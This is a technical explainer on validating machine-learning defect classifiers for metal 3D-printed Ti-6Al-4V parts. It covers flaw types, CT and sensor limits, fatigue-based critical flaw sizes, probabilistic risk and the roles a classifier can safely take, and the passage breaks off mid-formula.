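# Machine-learning quality assurance for metal additive manufacturing: validating and certifying defect classifiers for safety-critical parts

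## Metal printing, its internal flaws and the role of a learned classifier

Metal additive manufacturing, or metal 3D printing, builds a part layer by layer instead of cutting it from a block or casting it in a mould. Aerospace firms and makers of medical implants use it to produce shapes that are difficult to make by other methods and to merge many components into one. For example, switching to printing reduced the number of welds in a baffle for the RS-25 rocket engine from 127 to 4 (NASA, 2025).

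The method discussed here is laser powder bed fusion, in which a laser melts thin layers of metal powder. The main material is Ti-6Al-4V, a titanium alloy with 6% aluminium and 4% vanadium, common in both aircraft and implants. Printed Ti-6Al-4V can be as strong as conventionally made titanium, but the process sometimes leaves small voids inside the metal, where cracks can start under repeated loading. Manufacturers therefore need to find the dangerous voids before a part enters service. One way to find them is with a machine-learning classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort data into categories such as "flaw" and "sound metal".

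### The printing process

Software first slices a computer model of the part into layers, usually 20 to 100 micrometres (µm) thick according to ASTM's *Standard Guide for Nondestructive Examination of Metal Additively Manufactured Aerospace Parts*. In a closed chamber filled with argon to keep oxygen away from the hot metal, a blade spreads one layer of powder over a metal plate. Mirrors then steer a laser across the part's cross-section. The beam melts the powder and some of the solid metal beneath it, forming a small moving puddle called the melt pool, which freezes behind the beam into a track like a weld. Neighbouring tracks overlap. The plate then drops by one layer thickness and the cycle repeats. A part 100 mm tall with 30 µm layers takes more than 3,300 cycles.

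Four settings largely determine whether the tracks fuse properly: laser power *P*, scan speed *v*, the spacing *h* between tracks and the layer thickness *t*. Engineers often combine them into one number, the energy density:

η = P / (v · h · t)

Mishurova, Evsevleev and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the hot isostatic pressing effectiveness of laser powder bed fusion Ti-6Al-4V*, used a laser power of 175 W, a scan speed of 200 mm/s, a hatch spacing of 0.1 mm and a layer thickness of 0.03 mm. These settings give an energy density of about 292 joules per cubic millimetre, and pores made up 0.2% of the metal. Energy density is only a rough guide. Žnidarič, Nečemer and Glodež (2026) point out in their review, *Mechanical and Fatigue Properties of a Laser Powder Bed Fusion Ti6Al4V Alloy*, that different settings with the same energy density can produce different melt pools, cooling rates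 and stresses.

After the last layer, operators clear away the loose powder and cut the part from the plate. The metal at this stage holds internal stress, because the solid metal around each track kept it from shrinking freely as it cooled. A furnace treatment relieves the stress. It also changes the crystal structure of the titanium, which reduces its strength somewhat but makes it more ductile.

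Many parts then go through hot isostatic pressing, in which hot, high-pressure gas squeezes the softened metal from all sides until internal pores close. For Ti-6Al-4V, the gas is typically around 920 °C and 100 megapascals (about a thousand atmospheres). Mishurova and colleagues observed the process with a very bright X-ray source. The volume and number of pores both halved in about ten minutes, and after twenty minutes some 75% of the pores had closed or shrunk below the roughly 5 µm that the X-rays could resolve. Little changed after the first hour.

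Pressing cannot remove argon from pores in titanium, because argon atoms are too large to diffuse into the metal. The gas stays behind in a tiny compressed pore, and Žnidarič and colleagues note that such pores may grow again if the part later gets hot, though the evidence comes from electron-beam printing, a related process. Pressing also fails on any pore that opens to the surface, because the pressurizing gas flows into it. In the stainless-steel experiments in *Effect of Hot Isostatic Pressing on Porosity and Mechanical Properties*, pressing reduced closed porosity to below 0.25% but did not work on samples with a lot of open, connected porosity.

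### How flaws form

Inspectors call any discontinuity in the metal, such as a pore or crack, a flaw, whether or not it is harmful. A defect is a flaw that exceeds the part's acceptance limit, so the inspector must reject the part. ASTM also makes this distinction, but many research papers use "defect" for both, so readers should check which meaning applies to a reported detection rate of 90% of "defects".

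A lack-of-fusion flaw is a flat, irregular void where the powder or the layer below did not melt fully. The void may still contain loose powder. Too little laser energy or too little overlap between tracks can cause it. According to *Powder Spreading and Layer Deposition in Metal Powder Bed Fusion* (2026), the quality of the powder layer often matters just as much as laser settings, so identical settings can produce sound metal in one place and a void in another.

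Too much energy causes a different flaw, the keyhole pore. The laser boils the metal, and the recoil of the vapour pushes a deep, narrow cavity, the keyhole, into the melt pool. If the cavity becomes unstable and collapses, it leaves a rounded void at its root. Khairallah, Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *Laser powder-bed fusion additive manufacturing*, simulated the process for stainless steel. They found that pores formed this way at the bottom of the melt pool, and by other mechanisms at the edge of a track and at its end, where the laser powers down.

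A window of workable settings lies between the two. For Ti-6Al-4V, *Porous Ti-6Al-4V Architectures in Load-Bearing Orthopedic Reconstruction*, a 2026 review of implant research, cites scan speeds above 1,300 mm/s as prone to lack of fusion and speeds below 550 mm/s as prone to keyhole pores, but notes that the thresholds depend on the machine. Even inside the window, some small round gas pores remain, formed by argon caught in the melt or gas already inside the powder grains.

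Spatter is harder to prevent by adjusting the process settings. The melt pool throws out droplets, and the jet of vapour drags powder grains along with it. Gas flowing across the chamber carries most of this material off, but some lands on areas that the laser has yet to scan. *In-situ detection of redeposited spatter* (Schwerz, Raza and colleagues, 2021) studied this material in Hastelloy X, a nickel alloy, and found that the largest particles were about 200 µm across, against a median of 35 µm for the fresh powder. A particle of that size thickens the layer locally and weakens the beam before it reaches the metal beneath. The laser then does not melt all the way through, and a lack-of-fusion flaw forms under or beside the particle. *Observation of spatter-induced stochastic lack-of-fusion in laser powder bed fusion*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, also traced seemingly random lack-of-fusion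 flaws directly to spatter.

The damage from spatter depends on how much margin the print settings leave against lack of fusion. Schwerz, Bircher and colleagues (2023), in *In-situ detection of stochastic spatter-driven lack of fusion*, printed nine Hastelloy X specimens with already optimised settings, varying the layer thickness and scan speed. The three specimens with 80 µm layers had no lack-of-fusion flaws, while those with 150 µm layers had between 131 and 630 each. Across all nine, lack-of-fusion flaws made up about 9% of the flaws but 94% of the total flaw volume. The specimen with 131 of them was still 99.9% dense, so density alone is a poor guide to whether a part is safe.

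### Thin voids and fatigue

Computed tomography (CT), a three-dimensional X-ray scan, is the usual way to look for internal flaws in printed parts. Software reconstructs the part from X-ray images taken at many angles, as a grid of small cubes called voxels. Each voxel's grey value depends on how strongly the material in it absorbs X-rays, so a void appears dark. In a scan with 100 µm voxels, however, a flat void one 30 µm layer deep leaves metal filling about 70% of each voxel it crosses. Those voxels are only slightly darker than their neighbours, and the difference can be lost in the noise. Unmelted powder inside the void also absorbs X-rays, which reduces the contrast further.

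A common rule of thumb is that a feature's thinnest dimension must span about two voxels. The 30 µm void would then need 15 µm voxels. At that resolution, a detector 4,000 pixels wide can cover only about 60 mm of metal, so larger parts require larger voxels.

Burke, Jurez and colleagues (2024), in *NASA's Office Safety Mission Assurance Efforts to improve Non-destructive Evaluation Methods*, printed a sample with settings for the nickel alloy Inconel 718 and switched the laser off over chosen areas to leave unfused layers. CT showed none of these deliberate flaws, but a camera that recorded every layer during printing captured them all. The team then ground through the sample and photographed three planes. Each plane had only one or two voids that CT had missed, all left from the thicker gaps. The laser normally melts deeper than one layer, so it had probably fused the thinner gaps on later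 passes, after the camera had recorded them.

Results for Ti-6Al-4V are similar. *Efficacy of X-ray Computed Tomography for Flaw Detection* compared a CT scan of a thin section with automated grinding and microscopy of the same metal. The microscope images contained more than 1,000 flaws between 5 and 70 µm across, of which 52 could be confirmed in the CT data. Many of the others may have been too small to matter, but the count alone doesn't show how many.

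Whether a small flaw matters depends a good deal on where it is. Fatigue is the gradual cracking of metal under repeated loads, often at stresses the part could bear once without harm. A void concentrates stress around its edges, and each load cycle damages the metal there a little more until a crack starts. Tammas-Williams, Withers and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Porosity on Fatigue Crack Initiation*, tested Ti-6Al-4V made by electron beam, without hot isostatic pressing. In one series of 13 specimens, the fatal crack began at a pore in 11, and in 10 of those the pore lay very close to the surface. The team scanned four more specimens before testing them, and none cracked at its largest pore. This is probably because, in calculations, the stress around a pore rises steeply as the pore nears the surface, while a pore more than one diameter below the surface is almost unaffected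 by it.

A flaw's shape also matters. Engineers commonly measure a flaw by the square root of its area viewed along the load direction, so a flat void perpendicular to the load measures far larger than a round pore of equal volume. Žnidarič and colleagues cite averages of about 40 µm for lack-of-fusion flaws and 20 µm for gas pores in one set of laser-printed Ti-6Al-4V specimens.

Polishing the surface and pressing out the pores helps a great deal, but the metal can still crack under repeated loading. In another reviewed study, the stress that polished and pressed specimens could withstand fell from about 575 megapascals at ten million cycles to 483 at a billion, and cracking shifted from the surface to the interior. Machining can also turn a harmless internal pore into a surface pore by cutting down to it.

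### Quality assurance without machine learning

Manufacturers control quality mostly by controlling the process. They find settings that produce good metal, prove it with tests, and then freeze the settings, so that any change requires a new qualification. NASA bases its current qualification logic on a process frozen in this way. Under NASA's *Specification for Control and Qualification of Laser Powder Bed Fusion Metallurgical Processes* (2017), the evidence includes the microstructure of the printed metal and the shape of the melt pools in the top layer. Freezing the settings works well against systematic errors but does much less against spatter, which produced flaws in the Hastelloy X specimens even at good settings.

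Technicians check each build with test bars printed beside the part. They pull some until they break and may fatigue-test or section others. The bars share the part's powder and machine, but not its exact position or thermal history. Spatter in the Hastelloy X builds fell mainly near the gas outlet, so a bar at the other end of the plate could come out clean while the part did not. Thickness also has an effect. In *Agency Additive Manufacturing (AM) Certification Support Team (AACT) Risk Reduction*, a NASA assessment, Park, Tilson and colleagues (2024) document different flaw populations in copper-alloy specimens of different thickness. A tensile test can also give false reassurance, because a bar with serious flaws may keep its strength and lose only its ability to stretch.

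Nondestructive inspection comes next and examines the finished part without damaging it. Penetrant dye finds only flaws that open to the surface, and the rough surface of an unmachined print holds dye even where there are no flaws. Ultrasound reaches the interior, but in the 2021 Hastelloy X work its sensitivity was about 500 µm, and most of the flaws described above are far smaller.

CT does better on small samples, but scanning them at high resolution is slow. To get 5 µm voxels, Schwerz and colleagues had to cut their nickel-alloy specimens down to 5 × 6 × 29 mm so that the X-rays could pass through, and each scan took 5,801 four-second images, or almost six and a half hours of exposure. A part meant to fly can't be cut up this way. A large part needs coarse voxels, a dense alloy stops the X-rays, and an intricate shape means the X-rays pass through very different thicknesses of metal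 at different angles.

The last resort is to cut up a sample part and inspect the inside. This gives the most direct evidence, but only about the part it destroys. It is also slow, and Burke and colleagues limited their comparison to three planes because of the time sectioning takes. Printed parts also tend to be made in small batches, so destroying even one is expensive.

The parts that gain most from printing are often the hardest to inspect. Burke and colleagues describe a fuel injector that printing reduced from 163 pieces to 2. Inspectors could examine each of the original pieces before assembly, but most of those surfaces are now sealed inside the metal. Park and colleagues wrote their assessment for such cases, where neither inspection after printing nor a proof test (loading the part beyond its service stress) can adequately screen a critical part.

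### Where a classifier enters

A classifier can be used during printing or after it. During printing, it reads data from in-process monitoring, which records light, heat, sound or images as the machine works. *Localized keyhole pore prediction during laser powder bed fusion*, by a team including Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describes models trained to recognise from light and sound signals when keyhole pores formed in Ti-6Al-4V. Sensors can record each layer while it is still exposed, however intricate the finished part will be, but they record an event and not the final void. Later layers may heal the void and hot isostatic pressing may close it, so NASA's inspection specialists ask for proof of a causal link between the signal and the flaw that remains.

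In the second case, the classifier reads CT or X-ray images of the finished part and marks suspected flaws. A trained person would otherwise have to go through thousands of image slices. These images do show the final metal, but the classifier cannot find a void that left no trace in the scan, and the Ti-6Al-4V comparison suggests there may be many such voids.

A classifier can err by missing a flaw or by reporting one that isn't there. Suppose engineers divide a test block into 1,000 small regions, run the classifier, and then cut up the block to see which regions contain flaws. The counts below are invented for illustration.

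| | Flaw present | Metal sound |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier reports a flaw** | 18 found | 49 false alarms |
| **Classifier reports nothing** | 2 missed flaws | 931 correctly passed |

A missed flaw, or false negative, is a real flaw that the classifier does not report. A false alarm, or false positive, is a report of a flaw where the metal is sound. This classifier is right about 949 of 1,000 regions, or 94.9%. A program that never reported a flaw would be right about 98%, because only 20 regions contain one. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide when flaws are rare, and it is more useful to know that the classifier missed 2 of the 20 flaws.

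False alarms cost money because someone has to re-examine the part or a good part gets scrapped. Missed flaws can cost far more, but only some of them lead to an escape, which is a defective part that passes every check and reaches the customer. For that to happen, the flaw must be big enough or badly enough placed to count as a defect, and every other check must miss it too. A chain of checks gives more protection when the checks miss different flaws. For example, a classifier that learned to recognize flaws from CT scans could miss the same thin void as the CT inspection that follows it.

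## Deciding which flaws must be found and what the classifier may decide

Before anyone trains or tests a classifier, the engineers responsible for the part need to decide which flaws the inspection must not miss and what people will do based on the classifier's output. If they decide afterwards, they may be tempted to choose the flaw size that matters according to what the model detects well.

### Grading the part

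How strict the requirement must be depends first on what happens if the part breaks. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Additive Manufacturing* (2022) sorts printed aviation parts into four classes on this basis.

| Class | Consequence of failure | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| A | High | Failure can directly affect continued safe flight and landing, or cause serious or fatal injury |
| B | Medium | Failure can indirectly affect safe flight, cause minor injury or add significantly to the crew's workload |
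| C | Low | Failure has no effect on safe flight but may slightly reduce function or slightly raise workload |
| D | Negligible | Failure affects no function and puts no equipment or ground staff at risk |

A part's ASTM class does not depend on how likely the part is to fail. A heavily oversized bracket is still class A if its failure could bring down the aircraft. The classes also do not specify inspection levels, which have to come from other documents.

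NASA (2021) does attach inspection duties to its classes, but it has only three, and their letters don't match ASTM's. NASA's class C means negligible consequence, as ASTM's class D does, so a supplier who quotes "class C" should say which system it belongs to. A NASA class A part needs an inspection of its whole surface and volume, with a demonstrated ability to find flaws of a stated size. For class B, inspectors calibrate against physical reference standards and need not measure how reliably they find flaws. A classifier for class A parts therefore needs a target flaw size from the start.

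### The critical initial flaw size

That target comes from the critical initial flaw size, the largest flaw a new part could contain and still survive its required life with the required margin. NASA's *Guidance on Strength, Fatigue, and Fracture Control Requirements* (2024), a handbook for printed spaceflight parts, calculates this size for a crack in the worst possible direction. Most printing flaws are voids, but treating them as cracks of the same size is a safe simplification because a sharp crack grows more readily.

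The calculation rests on the stress intensity *K*, which measures how hard the load pulls at the crack's tip:

K = Y · σ · √(πa)

Here σ is the stress, *a* the depth of the crack and *Y* a factor for the shapes of the crack and the part. Over much of a crack's life, its growth per load cycle follows a power law:

da/dN = C · (ΔK)^m

ΔK is the range of *K* during one cycle, and *C* and *m* come from tests on the alloy. The part fails when *K* reaches the metal's fracture toughness. Engineers may count a pressurised part as failed earlier, once the crack has gone through the wall.

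To find the critical size, the analyst guesses a starting crack, lets it grow under the part's expected loads and checks whether it lasts long enough. If the part fails too early, the next guess is smaller. NASA asks for four service lives, not one, to allow for scatter. With constant loading and *m* = 3, there is no need to guess, because the growth law can be solved directly for the starting depth a₀ that reaches a final depth a_f after *N* cycles:

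1/√a₀ = 1/√a_f + N · C · (Y · Δσ · √π)³ / 2

As an example, a titanium wall 5 mm thick has a surface crack and is under a stress that cycles between zero and 400 megapascals (MPa) 5,000 times in a service life. The wall fails when the crack reaches the far side. The calculation uses a constant *Y* of 0.7 and a *C* of 3 × 10⁻¹¹, with lengths in metres and *K* in MPa√m. These are round numbers for illustration, not measured properties of a printed alloy. If the crack starts 1.8 mm deep, the wall would just last one service life. For the wall to last four, the crack could start no deeper than 0.39 mm, or 0.25 mm if the stress were 10% higher.

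In real analyses, NASA recommends raising the growth rates by 25% and cutting the toughness by 20% as a precaution, unless tests on representative metal justify smaller adjustments. The analyst must also repeat the calculation wherever stress, wall thickness or access for inspection changes, so one part can have many critical sizes.

A damage tolerance analysis runs the same calculation the other way. It starts from the largest flaw the inspection might miss and checks that the part survives four service lives with it. By convention that flaw is a90/95, the size an inspection has been shown, with 95% confidence, to detect at least 90% of the time. The part passes if a90/95 is smaller than the critical initial flaw size everywhere. Where it isn't, engineers can improve the inspection or thicken the metal locally, which lowers the stress and raises the critical initial flaw size.

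Two of NASA's conditions affect classifiers applied to CT scans. CT generally cannot supply the starting flaw size for this analysis without a special demonstration that it finds crack-like flaws. If the part undergoes hot isostatic pressing, the analysis must use the flaw size measured before pressing, because pressing may close a flaw without bonding its faces. A classifier used for this purpose therefore needs scans made before pressing.

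Some lightly loaded parts can skip the 90/95 demonstration, even if their failure would be catastrophic. The conditions include a peak stress below 30% of the metal's ultimate strength, a proof test, and either a peak stress below the fatigue limit or an analysis showing that a part with a 0.127 mm crack would survive four lifetimes with the cyclic stress increased by 50%. Parts that meet the conditions need only an ordinary quality inspection, if NASA's fracture control board agrees. Pressure vessels and primary thrust structures don't qualify.

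### A worked example for Ti-6Al-4V

A vibrating part may see many millions of load cycles, and at that number the designer usually wants no crack to grow to failure at all. The Japanese engineer Yukitaka Murakami devised a widely used formula for this case. For an internal flaw it gives the fatigue limit, the stress amplitude below which the flaw should not cause failure:

σ_w = 1.56 · (HV + 120) / (√area)^(1/6)

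The result is in MPa. HV is the metal's Vickers hardness, and √area is the square root of the flaw's area viewed along the load direction, in micrometres. The formula assumes fully reversed loading, in which the metal is pulled and pushed equally hard (a loading ratio of −1). It holds for flaws with a √area of up to about 1,000 µm.

For a round void 200 µm across in Ti-6Al-4V with a hardness of 350, √area is 0.886 times the diameter, or 177 µm. The sixth root of 177 is 2.37. The numerator is 1.56 × 470 = 733, so the fatigue limit is 733 / 2.37, or about 309 MPa. For a flaw at the surface, the constant is 1.43 instead of 1.56. The table also includes a 661 µm void, a size taken from published detection tests.

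| Void diameter | √area | Limit, internal flaw | Limit, surface flaw of equal √area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 µm | 177 µm | 309 MPa | 284 MPa |
| 661 µm | 586 µm | 253 MPa | 232 MPa |

Both voids are within the formula's range. If the load cycles between zero and a maximum tension, Murakami's correction for loading ratio lowers all four figures by about 17%, for example from 309 to 258 MPa.

Making the void more than three times as wide lowers the limit by only 18%. An engineer setting a requirement, however, knows the stress and needs the tolerable flaw size, which varies with the inverse sixth power of the stress. For a surface region with a stress amplitude of 220 MPa, the formula tolerates a √area of 813 µm. For class A parts, NASA recommends multiplying cyclic loads by 1.5 in fatigue analysis. That raises the stress to 330 MPa and reduces the tolerable √area to 71 µm, which corresponds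 to a round void about 80 µm across. Ultrasound might find the larger flaw, but a CT scan with 100 µm voxels would miss the smaller one. An error of 10% in the stress changes the tolerable size by a factor of almost 1.8, so time spent on the stress analysis may be worth more than time spent on the classifier.

The formula has other limitations. It treats a flaw as isolated, although two neighbouring pores can act as one larger flaw. It also describes a fatigue limit at around ten million cycles, but NASA does not assume that printed metals have any stress below which they last forever. The pressed and polished titanium described earlier kept weakening beyond ten million cycles, which is consistent with NASA's position.

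### Why one limit for the whole part is a poor requirement

Both calculations need the stress at the flaw, and printed parts often have shapes in which stress varies a great deal. In a report for Penn State, *Model built on lab tests predicts how complex 3D-printed metal parts will fail*, Lucas (2026) describes how researchers there tested the effect of this variation. They printed titanium alloy brackets made of dozens of connected struts, with pores of known sizes placed in some of them. They checked the pore sizes by CT and pulled the brackets until they broke. A model built from tests on simple bars, which accounted for both pore size and how the surrounding metal was loaded, predicted the breaking load across a wide range of pore sizes and positions. It also identified where nearly every bracket fractured.

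The team then simulated more than 1,000 brackets with the random pores typical of printed metal. These pores had almost no effect on simple test bars, but they made the brackets weaker on average and less consistent. Testing only bars can therefore overstate how well a material tolerates pores. However, the regions that could not tolerate pores made up only a small fraction of the bracket's volume, and the model can calculate the largest tolerable pore at each point for a given load.

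A classifier needs a requirement like this map, which shows where a missed flaw matters. But the tests broke the brackets with a single steady pull and did not cover fatigue. Under repeated loads, the tolerable pores could be much smaller, and the critical regions might be elsewhere.

### Adding up the risk

Damage tolerance analysis assumes that the worst flaw is present in the worst place. For a part with many highly stressed regions and few flaws, this can be very pessimistic. The probabilistic version asks how likely such a flaw is. It divides the part into zones with similar stress, flaw population and inspection quality, and for each zone combines how often flaws occur, the chance that inspection misses them and the chance that they grow to failure in service:

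p = n · ∫ f(a) · [1 − POD(a)] · F(a) da

In this expression, *n* is the expected number of flaws in the zone and f(a) is the distribution of their sizes. F(a) is the chance that a flaw of size *a* causes failure within the service life, which analysts usually find by running the crack-growth calculation many times with randomly varied inputs. POD(a), the probability of detection, is the chance that an inspection finds a flaw of that size. The detection curve therefore removes from the calculation the flaws that inspection would catch. When the risk in each zone is small, the zone risks can be added to give the risk for the part. NASA mentions less than one failure in a million as a target that a project might set where lives depend on the part.

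An invented part with a single zone shows how the terms interact.

| Flaw size | Flaws per part | Chance of a miss | Chance that a missed flaw causes failure | Failures per million parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 µm | 0.5 | 95% | 0 | 0 |
| 300 µm | 0.002 | 40% | 0.1% | 0.8 |
| 600 µm | 0.0001 | 5% | 10% | 0.5 |

The total is 1.3 per million, just over the target. Halving the misses at 300 µm lowers it to 0.9, but halving them at 600 µm lowers it only to 1.05, which is still too high. Finding every 100 µm flaw would not change the total, but it would raise the classifier's overall detection rate from about 5% to almost 100%, because more than 99% of all flaws are that size. A single detection rate across all sizes is therefore close to useless for this purpose, and even a90/95 gives only one point on the probability-of-detection curve.

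This approach is best established in aircraft engines. The FAA's *Fatigue Life of Nickel Powder Rotating Life-Limited Parts* (2023), guidance from the US aviation regulator, applies it to engine discs made by compacting nickel powder, a different process from printing. The simplest method in the guidance treats each inclusion or pore as a crack from the first flight. A less pessimistic method adds the cycles needed for a crack to form, and the smallest inclusions will probably never start one.

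Rare, very large flaws, often called rogue flaws, are hard to count because the small amount of metal a laboratory can test is unlikely to contain one. The FAA suggests combining several measuring methods. In one, engineers break large bars, measure the biggest inclusion on each fracture surface and use extreme-value statistics to estimate the biggest one to expect in a much larger volume. The FAA also wants the finished calculation checked against tests, including tests that reproduce how real components behave.

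Much less data exists for printed parts, and NASA sees missing data as perhaps the biggest obstacle to using the method. One fallback is to assume that every part contains one rogue flaw in the worst place and to treat only its size as random. The handbook also suggests that in-process monitoring might help to establish how often flaws occur, which would give a classifier a second role in the calculation. But a classifier that misses 40% of the flaws at 300 µm will also undercount them by 40%, and the calculated risk will be too low unless engineers correct the count with the detection curve.

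### What the classifier may decide

A classifier can be adequate for one job and unacceptable for another, even with the same error rates. Four uses can be roughly ordered by how much depends on the classifier, from least to most.

| Use | What happens after a missed flaw | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Warning that the process is drifting | The usual inspection still takes place | The signal changes reliably when the process does |
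| Directing inspection to suspect places | The usual inspection still takes place, if nobody cuts it back elsewhere | Flagged places contain flaws more often than others |
| Supplementing inspection | The part may be released on the classifier's word where other methods are weak | A proven link from signal to final flaw, and a measured detection curve |
| Replacing inspection | Nothing else is likely to catch the flaw | All of that, for every kind of flaw that inspection would have found |

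NASA mainly distinguishes between monitoring that directs inspection and monitoring that supplements it. *Role of NDE and In Situ Process Monitoring in Managing Risk* (Lanigan, 2023), a presentation from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, separates process control from part quality. When used for process control, the monitor detects problems and drift during the build and may help inspectors decide where to look, but nobody relies on it to measure the quality of the part. When it is used for part quality, its output is evidence about the finished metal, and NASA treats it like any other inspection. The user must know its probability of detection, investigate every indication and have proof before dismissing one as a false alarm. A false-alarm rate that was a nuisance in process control can therefore become a serious expense.

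Directing inspection is the use most likely to drift across this line unnoticed. If inspectors still scan the whole part as before and look harder at the flagged places, a miss by the classifier does no additional harm. If they start scanning only the flagged places, the classifier is in effect accepting the rest of the part, and that use needs evidence to support it.

For the part-quality function, Lanigan (2022) writes in *Role of NDE and In-Situ Process Monitoring in Managing Risk* that engineers first establish how the monitoring signal relates to the final state of the metal. They can then work out what a flaw of the critical size looks like in the data and test whether the system meets the 90/95 requirement.

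The first of these steps is difficult, as the nickel-alloy sample with deliberately unfused layers suggested. Duquette, Lanigan and Mavo, in *In Situ Monitoring for Defect Detection and Certification of AM*, break down the results by thickness, with nine flaws built at each. Sectioning found none of the flaws that were two layers (80 µm) thick, two at three layers, two at four, seven at five, seven at six, and all nine at seven layers (280 µm). It found 27 of the 54 flaws in total, so a classifier that recognised every unfused patch in the camera images would have been wrong about the finished metal half the time. The same presentation calls probability of detection for in-process monitoring "uncharted territory".

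In the hypothetical single-zone part, inspection misses 40% of the 300 µm flaws. If a supplementary classifier also misses 40%, and its misses are unrelated to those of the inspection, the two together miss 16%. If both miss the same thin voids, the combined miss rate stays at 40%.

Under NASA's current rules, even a qualified monitoring method cannot completely replace inspection of the finished part. Caution is also warranted because a camera that images each layer cannot record a crack that opens later, as the part cools or is cut from the build plate.

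More elaborate equipment does not move a system up this ladder. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to In Situ Process Monitoring*, from the standards body SAE, grades monitoring systems from level 0, which only follows the machine's inputs, to level 5, which finds flaws and corrects them automatically. The levels describe functions, so a system could rank high with no measured detection curve. Automatic correction would also alter a frozen process during the build, which NASA does not allow without prior approval.

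The role of a classifier that reads CT scans can expand in similar steps, though CT scanning is already an accepted kind of inspection. The classifier may show a human reader the most suspicious slices first, act as a second reader or replace the human reader. If it replaces the human reader, an a90/95 established with human readers no longer applies, because that test measured the scanner and reader together. The manufacturer has to measure a90/95 for the scanner and classifier together, on flaws around the critical size.

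## Choosing the sensors and the model

The critical initial flaw size limits the choice of sensor before the choice of model. In the Ti-6Al-4V example, a highly stressed surface region could tolerate a round void only about 80 µm across. Cameras that cover the whole build plate usually have pixels at least that large. In *Machine Learning Enabled Sensor Fusion for In Situ Defect Detection*, Snow, Scime and colleagues (2024) worked with pixels of roughly 100 µm and did not expect any algorithm to easily detect flaws smaller than two or three pixels, which puts the practical limit near 300 µm. Such a system could still warn of drift or cover regions under lower stress, but a better network would not make it fit to accept the highly stressed region.

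### What each sensor records

| Sensor | What it measures | Level of detail | What may leave no trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible-light layer camera | Light reflected from the surface after melting and after powder spreading | Pixels of about 80 to 250 µm | Any void beneath an even surface |
| Near-infrared long exposure (optical tomography) | Glow of the hot metal, added up over a layer | Pixels of about 100 µm | Single keyhole pores and small gas pores |
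| Photodiode on the laser's path | Total glow from around the melt pool, as a rapid series of readings | Each reading averages the whole pool | Some spatter particles |
| Surface height mapping | Height of the powder or metal | 1 to 10 µm vertically | Any void sealed under a level surface |

Resolution matters a good deal for layer cameras. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *In-Situ Process Monitoring Evaluation and Demonstration Using Advanced Characterization* describes an EOS M290 printer with a 1-megapixel visible-light camera, which gives pixels about 250 µm wide across a 250 mm plate. Layer cameras are good at showing streaks from a damaged powder blade, patches without enough powder, and edges that have swollen above the surface. Snow and colleagues say that visible images alone cannot reveal flaws below the surface.

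Optical tomography uses a near-infrared camera, not X-rays, to add up the glow from a whole layer into one image, so overheated areas look bright. The image doesn't record when the light was emitted, and a keyhole that collapses in a fraction of a millisecond adds almost nothing to the total. Brightness also changes for harmless reasons. Parikh, Mundada and Roy, in *Predictive Qualification of Laser Powder Bed Fusion*, printed 142 bullet-shaped Ti-6Al-4V specimens in one build and found that the grey values varied with the camera's position, the gas flow, the scan direction and the shape of the part.

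A photodiode produces a stream of numbers, which software turns into a map by placing each reading where the laser was at that moment. At the 1,250 mm/s scan speed in the Ti-6Al-4V build, a diode that takes 50,000 readings a second would take one every 25 µm. The map's resolution is coarser than 25 µm because each reading includes light from the whole melt pool, which was 200 to 300 µm wide in the stainless steel examined by Hyer, Scime and colleagues (2025) in *Demonstrating Advanced Sensors for In Situ Monitoring Toward Qualification of Nuclear-Relevant Components*.

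High-speed melt-pool cameras also record the pool's shape, but they either cover a small area or produce unwieldy amounts of data. Hyer and colleagues built a two-colour pyrometer, which calculates temperature from the ratio of light in two infrared bands, without needing a value for how strongly the metal's surface radiates. It tracked the metal cooling during pauses of about 10 µs between laser pulses, which their near-infrared cameras and single photodiodes could not do.

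For height mapping, a projector casts light and dark stripes on the bed and a camera records how the surface bends them. Hyer and colleagues tested a commercial system on an inverted pyramid, chosen because its overhanging edges tend to rise. By layer 80 the height map showed deviations of more than 400 µm, but the system's software flagged only minor areas because it searched for sharp features such as streaks, and the swelling was gradual. In a second build the heights differed from the plan by about ten times the layer thickness, which the team found hard to explain. A buyer therefore has to test the measurement and the detection software separately.

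Most of these signals show a disturbance, not the flaw itself. For example, a spatter particle that lands on the part looks much the same whether or not the laser later melts through it. In the nickel alloy Inconel 718, Snow and colleagues found a spatter particle that stood out clearly in optical tomography but appeared in neither of two photodiode signals. Their network also mistook some real flaws for harmless spatter.

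Several sensors can detect more kinds of disturbance than one, but each adds calibration work and can fail. Snow and colleagues planned to remove their sensors one by one to see which ones the network needed, but ran out of time. Buyers of a multi-sensor system should ask for that test.

### Networks that label every pixel

Peregrine, software from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, is the best-documented example of a segmentation network, which labels every pixel in an image. In *Peregrine*, Scime, Snow and colleagues describe how operators first print a pattern of dots, which the software uses to correct each camera's distortion. The software then aligns the images with the part's design, so that a given pixel shows the same spot in every image, and evens out the lighting.

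The input is a stack of these aligned images. In the nickel-alloy work, the stack combined visible light, near-infrared and photodiode maps for the layer being assessed, the one below and the one above. The neighbouring layers help because a disturbance that disappears in the next layer may have healed. Including the layer above delays the result, since the network cannot assess a layer until the machine has finished the next one.

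Small filters, 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 pixels, slide across the stack and respond to patterns such as edges and bright spots. The main branch of the network repeatedly shrinks the image, so that each value describes a larger area, then enlarges it to recover the position of each feature. Other branches add context from the rest of the layer. Training adjusts the filters until the output matches the labels that people assigned to pixels, partly from CT scans. A first model typically needs about 20 million labelled pixels, or four layers. Fixed rules then compare the result with the part's design and remove objects of the wrong size or shape. These rules can delete a real flaw, so any test of the network must include them.

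### Several labels per pixel, and "unknown"

Oak Ridge's earlier network gave each pixel exactly one label. If a part had no CT scan, a person could see that a pixel was printed metal but could not rule out a flaw underneath, so the pixel had to stay out of the training data. As a result, the network did badly on parts unlike the scanned ones and reported too many flaws in the blocks printed to produce spatter.

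The newer dynamic multilabel segmentation network makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each label, so a pixel can be both "printed metal" and "boundary between laser stripes". During training, the software can skip the flaw label wherever there is no CT scan.

The change also lets the network report that it does not recognise a pixel. The usual formula for a one-label network converts the raw scores *z* into probabilities that must add up to one:

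p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

A multi-label network scores each label independently:

p_k = 1 / (1 + exp(−z_k))

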